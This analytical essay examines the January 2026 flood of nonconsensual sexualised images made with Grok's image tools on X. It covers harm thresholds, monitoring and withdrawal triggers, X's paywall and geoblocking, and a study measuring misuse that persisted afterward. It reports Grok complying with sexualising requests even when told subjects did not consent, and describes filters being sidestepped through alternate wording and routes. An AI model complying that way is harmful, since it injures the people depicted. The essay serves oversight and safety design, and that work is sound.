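50 / (0.002 × 1) = 25,000 abusive requests a day

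If 2 percent of requests are abusive, the company would need better filters or a faster way to withdraw the feature once volume exceeds 1.25 million images a day.

The limit of 50 is a moral judgment, so testing can't determine it. If the company sets the limit before seeing the results, a team with a launch date will find it harder to decide that 60 is close enough. The company also needs a separate limit for each kind of harm.

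If the company published the weights instead, it could no longer count on three days. If people made the same 5,000 abusive requests a day for three years, and half succeeded after fine-tuning, they would produce about 2.7 million harmful pictures. People could have made many of those with existing models, so the company would have to estimate how many its release added. Even if the release added only one in 1,000, that would be about 2,700 pictures, or 54 times the company's limit.

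## Watching the first days and withdrawing a feature

X took eight days to restrict Grok's image tools after sexualised images of women began to flood the platform. Based on Conger and colleagues' count, which averages 200,000 of these images a day, switching the tools off after the first day would have prevented about 1.6 million of them. A company that commits to withdrawing a feature within a day, as in the launch example, must prepare before launch. It needs live counts of misuse, thresholds that trigger action, a way for people to report pictures of themselves, and a named person who can switch the feature off.

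### What to have ready on launch day

Blocked requests are the easiest sign of misuse to count. The filters don't record the harmful pictures they miss, but the miss rate from the launch tests gives an estimate. If the filters miss 0.2 percent of abusive requests and have blocked 25,000, about 50 harmful pictures probably got through. A sudden drop in blocked requests may mean that users have found a wording the filters don't detect.

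Staff should therefore check delivered pictures too. Suppose 3 percent of a service's pictures are normally sexualised, and staff check 100 random pictures an hour, raising the alarm if ten or more are sexualised. A false alarm would occur by chance about once every seven weeks. If the share rose to 20 percent, a single check would almost certainly detect the increase. About half of Grok's images in the last week of December showed people in minimal attire, so this check would have raised the alarm within an hour.

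Random checks work poorly for rarer material. In the Center for Countering Digital Hate's sample, about one Grok image in 200 was sexualised and likely to show a child. At that rate, an hourly sample of 100 would contain no such image about 60 percent of the time, so the provider also needs a dedicated classifier for CSAM. Random checks also expose users' private pictures to staff, and the provider should tell users about the checks.

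The threshold for withdrawing the feature has to allow for harm that continues while staff react. If the total number of harmful pictures doubles every d hours, and switching the feature off takes w hours, then

trigger = limit / 2^(w/d)

The table uses the limit of 50 harmful pictures from the launch example.

| Time needed to switch off | Trigger if misuse doubles daily | Trigger if misuse doubles every 6 hours |
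|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 49 pictures | 45 pictures |
| 6 hours | 42 pictures | 25 pictures |
| 24 hours | 25 pictures | 3 pictures |

If the number of harmful pictures doubled every six hours, a team that waited until it had counted 50 and then took 24 hours to withdraw the feature would end up with 800. The provider should rehearse the withdrawal and use the measured time in this calculation, because it may well be longer than the engineers expect.

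People who find fakes of themselves can report pictures that every filter missed. Riana Pfefferkorn told PBS that other people can post pictures of someone who has never joined X or used Grok, so the reporting form has to work without an account. After a report, staff should remove the picture, review the account that requested it and look for other pictures of the same person. Fontana and colleagues recommend checking for such repeated targeting.

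On 5 January, a woman on X replied to a sexualised picture of herself by demanding its immediate deletion. Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) describes a lawsuit by the mother of one of Musk's children, who says that she asked publicly and privately for such images to come down and that xAI failed to remove them. No court has tested that claim yet. A provider can avoid such disputes by recording when each report arrived and what staff did about it. It can also let people refuse edits in advance. A large group of US attorneys general asked xAI to give every X user control over whether Grok could edit their content, according to the Office of the Attorney General for D.C.'s *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit* images.

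Staff also need to know what to include when they report suspected CSAM. Harrison Dupré writes in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (2026) that NCMEC found more than 90 percent of xAI's reports useless because they lacked key information.

The person who can switch the feature off must be reachable at night and free to act without asking the people responsible for growth. This is hard if the company's owner likes the feature. According to Harrison Dupré, Musk at first laughed at the pictures, and he praised the growth in X's users. A written threshold would have given a manager at X grounds to object, though it couldn't have forced Musk to agree.

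### X's two restrictions

By 9 January, Grok was telling most users on X that they needed a subscription to generate or edit images. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) notes that both had been free up to a daily limit. On 14 January, X said it had stopped everyone, including subscribers, from using Grok's public account to edit pictures of real people to show them in bikinis or other revealing clothing.

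X also announced *geoblocking*, or blocking based on a user's location. Where such images are illegal, users could no longer make them through the public account or the Grok tab on X. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s X Says It Will (Sort of) Crack Down* describes the different rules for each way of accessing Grok.

| Where people used Grok | From 9 January | From 14 January |
|---|---|---|
| Public replies on X | Subscribers only | Subscribers only, with edits of real people into revealing clothing blocked |
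| Grok tab on X | Free | Free, with images of real people in revealing clothing blocked where they are illegal |
| Grok's own app and website | Free | Free, without the new restrictions |

The day after the announcement, Gizmodo asked Grok's website for a picture of Musk in a bikini. The website produced it and would also remove the bikini.

AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), an update to Bouchaud's report, found that the share of the public account's images showing people in minimal attire had fallen below 10 percent by 13 and 14 January. X announced the block only on the evening of the 14th, so most of the drop came before the announcement. X may have tightened its filters before saying so, or the paywall may have disproportionately deterred users who wanted such pictures.

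The total number of images also fell after the paywall, so the number of people shown in minimal attire must have fallen more steeply than the share. For example, if the total fell to a fifth and the share fell from 50 to 10 percent, the number would have fallen to one twenty-fifth of its earlier level.

The block was still too literal. Conger and colleagues found that Grok now mostly ignored requests for bikinis but put women into leotards and one-piece bathing suits. A rule against sexualising a real person would have covered all three garments.

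Nine Reuters reporters tested the Grok chatbot with clothed photographs of themselves and one another. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports that Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests between 14 and 16 January, and for 29 of 43 on 27 and 28 January. If nothing had changed between the two rounds, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten, so the test is weak evidence of improvement.

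In 31 of the first 45 cases, the reporters had warned Grok that the person pictured was particularly vulnerable. Filters usually have to infer whether the person pictured consented, but these requests included that information. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama declined identical or nearly identical requests, so companies already knew how to build a chatbot that would refuse them.

AI Forensics found that Grok's app and website could also produce full nudity and sexual acts. On 19 January it was still finding generated pictures of people who appeared to be minors, and it reported the pictures to French regulators. A provider's emergency switch therefore has to cover every route to the model. If engineers must change the public account, the website and the app separately, misuse can continue until they have changed all three.

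In November 2026, after Oregon and Virginia sued over the images, X said it had "acted promptly" when people misused Grok's image tools earlier in the year. X took eight days to act, which is quick compared with a regulator's investigation but slow for a tool that published its results to a huge audience.

### Why a paywall is a weak safeguard

X defended the paywall as a way to hold abusers accountable. This argument has some merit, since Citizen Digital's *Grok limits AI image editing to paid users after nudes backlash* notes that subscribers must give X their card and personal details, which makes them easier to trace.

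But a card number deters abuse only if the company uses it. 404 Media's *Masterful Gambit* found that people who paid $8 a month could still get Grok to make the same kind of abusive edits. Someone making 100 abusive pictures a month would pay 8 cents for each, but would pay $8 for just one if X suspended the account after the first.

The paywall also gives the company a reason to tolerate abuse, since it earns money from every abuser who subscribes. A spokesperson for the British prime minister said X had merely turned the making of unlawful images into "a premium service". X's paywall was also easy to avoid, because the same tools remained free elsewhere.

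xAI did eventually go after a user. Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*, reports that in July the company sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children. One lawsuit half a year later probably does less to deter people than suspending accounts within hours would.

### What still got through in February and March

Fontana and colleagues made the best measurement of misuse after the restrictions. X had declined their request for research access under EU law, so they used ten of their own accounts to visit Grok's public replies at random times. Between 19 February and 27 March 2026 they collected 2,039,067 conversations. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of these, but they could no longer retrieve the images from 1,436, which left 50,041 conversations to analyse.

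An AI model, Qwen3.5, screened each request and the pictures before and after the edit for conversations in which a user explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok complied. It flagged 2,643 conversations. One researcher checked them all by hand and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05 percent of all the conversations analysed. Without the 57 cases in which users presented themselves as the person pictured, the share is 2.94 percent. The misuse continued throughout the five weeks, and the share rose slightly above 6 percent on one day.

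The next table gives the kinds of edit in the confirmed cases. The percentages add up to more than 100 because three-quarters of the conversations involved at least two kinds.

| Kind of edit | Share of confirmed cases |
|---|---|
| More revealing clothing | 60.4% |
| A sexualised outfit | 54.1% |
| Removing clothing or increasing nudity | 42.2% |
| A particular costume | 28.4% |
| Added effects, props or people | 25.5% |
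| A different pose or angle | 20.2% |
| Different or more transparent material | 14.7% |
| Enlarged body parts | 10.3% |
| A different cut of garment | 9.9% |
| Swimwear | 5.2% |
| Changed facial features | 5.1% |

Swimwear is near the bottom, perhaps because X's January block named bikinis, but nobody can be sure without similar figures from before the block. A language model assigned these categories from written summaries, so the percentages are approximate, but stricter scoring left the order almost unchanged.

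In 85.9 percent of cases, the user targeted one person. Content creators made up 25.1 percent of the people pictured, celebrities 23.9 percent and politicians 5.3 percent. Musk was among the most frequent targets. In a check of 200 targets, the model correctly classified whether a person appeared feminine or masculine 99.5 percent of the time, but it was right about their public role only 52 percent of the time. The figure of 22.7 percent for private individuals is therefore uncertain, and Fontana and colleagues think it is too low.

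Three researchers checked the main result by independently labelling 200 conversations, half of which the model had flagged. They agreed fairly well, at about 0.73 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They disagreed mostly about whether a picture was intimate or showed a real person. Judged against their majority labels, the model missed less than 2 percent of the requests it should have flagged, but it also flagged many innocent ones.

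That check gives limited reassurance because it included only 100 of the roughly 47,400 conversations, out of 50,041, that the model had not flagged. If 1 percent of the unflagged conversations were genuine cases, the researchers missed about 470, and the true rate was 4 percent. The missing images could also raise the rate, since X or its users may have deleted some of them for being abusive. But even if all 1,436 conversations with missing images were abusive, adding them to the confirmed cases would raise the rate to only 5.8 percent.

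The study covers only public replies. In June, WIRED found that Grok's website was still hosting sexualised images of famous women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. xAI removed the images WIRED found. A provider that tightens its filters also has to search for images that the earlier filters let through, or those images will stay online until a journalist or victim finds them.

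Journalists see only a small part of the problem. NewsX reports that an NBC News review in April found dozens of such images posted on X within a month. Fontana and colleagues had confirmed about 41 cases a day in only a sample of Grok's conversations.

### Three percent and 65 percent

The 3 percent from March and the Center for Countering Digital Hate's 65 percent from January are based on counts of different things, so comparing them can't show that X eliminated about 95 percent of the abuse.

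The Center counted images, while Fontana and colleagues counted conversations. If a user got Grok to make five sexualised pictures of a colleague in one thread, the January figure could include all five, but the later figure would rise by only one. The Center's definition was also broader, so a picture of an imaginary woman on a beach would count towards the January figure but not the later one.

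Fontana and colleagues have no data from before X's restrictions, so they can't say whether abuse, as they define it, rose or fell. AI Forensics' figures are better evidence of a decline because the same group examined the public account both times. The share of images showing people in minimal attire appears to have fallen by at least four-fifths in about two weeks. Some of those images were harmless, however, so the share of abusive ones may have fallen by more or less.

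### What suspending accounts could do

The 1,526 confirmed cases came from 839 users, about 4 percent of everyone in the sample who asked for an image. Of these users, 669 had one case each. The other 170 accounted for 857 cases, or 56.2 percent of the total, and the nine most active had 309. X had already limited the public account to subscribers, so these people had presumably given the company their payment details. The repeated cases continued throughout the study, which is hard to reconcile with X's claim that the paywall would help it hold abusers accountable.

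If X had banned every user immediately after the first case, those 170 people would have had one case each, and the ban would have prevented

(857 − 170) / 1,526 = 45 percent

This assumes that X notices every case at once and that nobody returns under a new name. If X notices each case with probability d, a user who would otherwise make k abusive requests makes on average

(1 − (1 − d)^k) / d

before the ban. The nine most active users averaged about 34 cases each and the other 161 repeat users about 3.4, which gives these rough results:

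| Share of cases that X notices | Cases that bans would prevent |
|---|---|
| All | 45% |
| Half | 36% |
| One in five | 25% |

Even poor detection would help a good deal, because the heaviest users give the company many chances to notice them. If half the banned users came back and continued undetected, the benefits would be about half as large.

The true benefit could also be larger, because some of the 669 people with one case may have made other abusive requests that the researchers didn't collect. But a ban can't prevent a user's first case. First cases made up 55 percent of this sample, and only better filters would have stopped them.

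A company shouldn't ban people automatically because a classifier like this one flags them. The researcher who checked the 2,643 flagged conversations rejected 1,117 of them, or 42 percent. A fairer system would pause an account's access to image editing as soon as the classifier flags a request and let a person decide whether to ban the user. The flagged conversations averaged 71 a day, so one reviewer spending a minute on each could have checked a day's worth in little more than an hour. Covering all of X's traffic would take more reviewers, but perhaps not many for a company of its size.

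### Faster withdrawals elsewhere

Other companies have also had to restrict an image or video tool soon after people misused it or it went wrong.

| Product | What went wrong | First substantial action | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Designer, January 2024 | Fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift, which journalists linked to the tool | Tighter safeguards | About five days after the images spread on X |
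| Google Gemini, February 2024 | Historically absurd pictures, such as ethnically diverse Nazi-era soldiers | A pause on all pictures of people | One day after Google acknowledged the problem |
| Sora 2, October 2025 | Disrespectful videos of Martin Luther King Jr. | A block on depictions of King | 16 days after launch |
| Grok on X, January 2026 | Sexualised edits of real people | The paywall, then the block | 8 days, then 14 |

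Google was fastest, probably because its engineers stopped all pictures of people without first working out which were acceptable. Google also ran the whole product, and the pictures embarrassed it directly. Microsoft had to find and close particular gaps in its safeguards, which usually takes longer.

The person harmed matters too. Swift is one of the most famous people in the world, and King's estate could negotiate directly with OpenAI. Most of the women Grok undressed in images had no such influence, and X had record traffic at the time. Four cases are too few to separate these explanations, but they suggest that a provider's response speed shouldn't depend on who complains.

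Turning off a whole feature also takes it away from people who use it properly. Google took about six months to start bringing back pictures of people. A provider can shorten the wait by preparing a narrower setting in advance, such as one that blocks edits of people but still lets users change the colours in a landscape. Before restoring the full feature, the provider should update its launch tests with the requests that got past its safeguards, rerun the tests, and reopen the feature to a small group under a daily cap.
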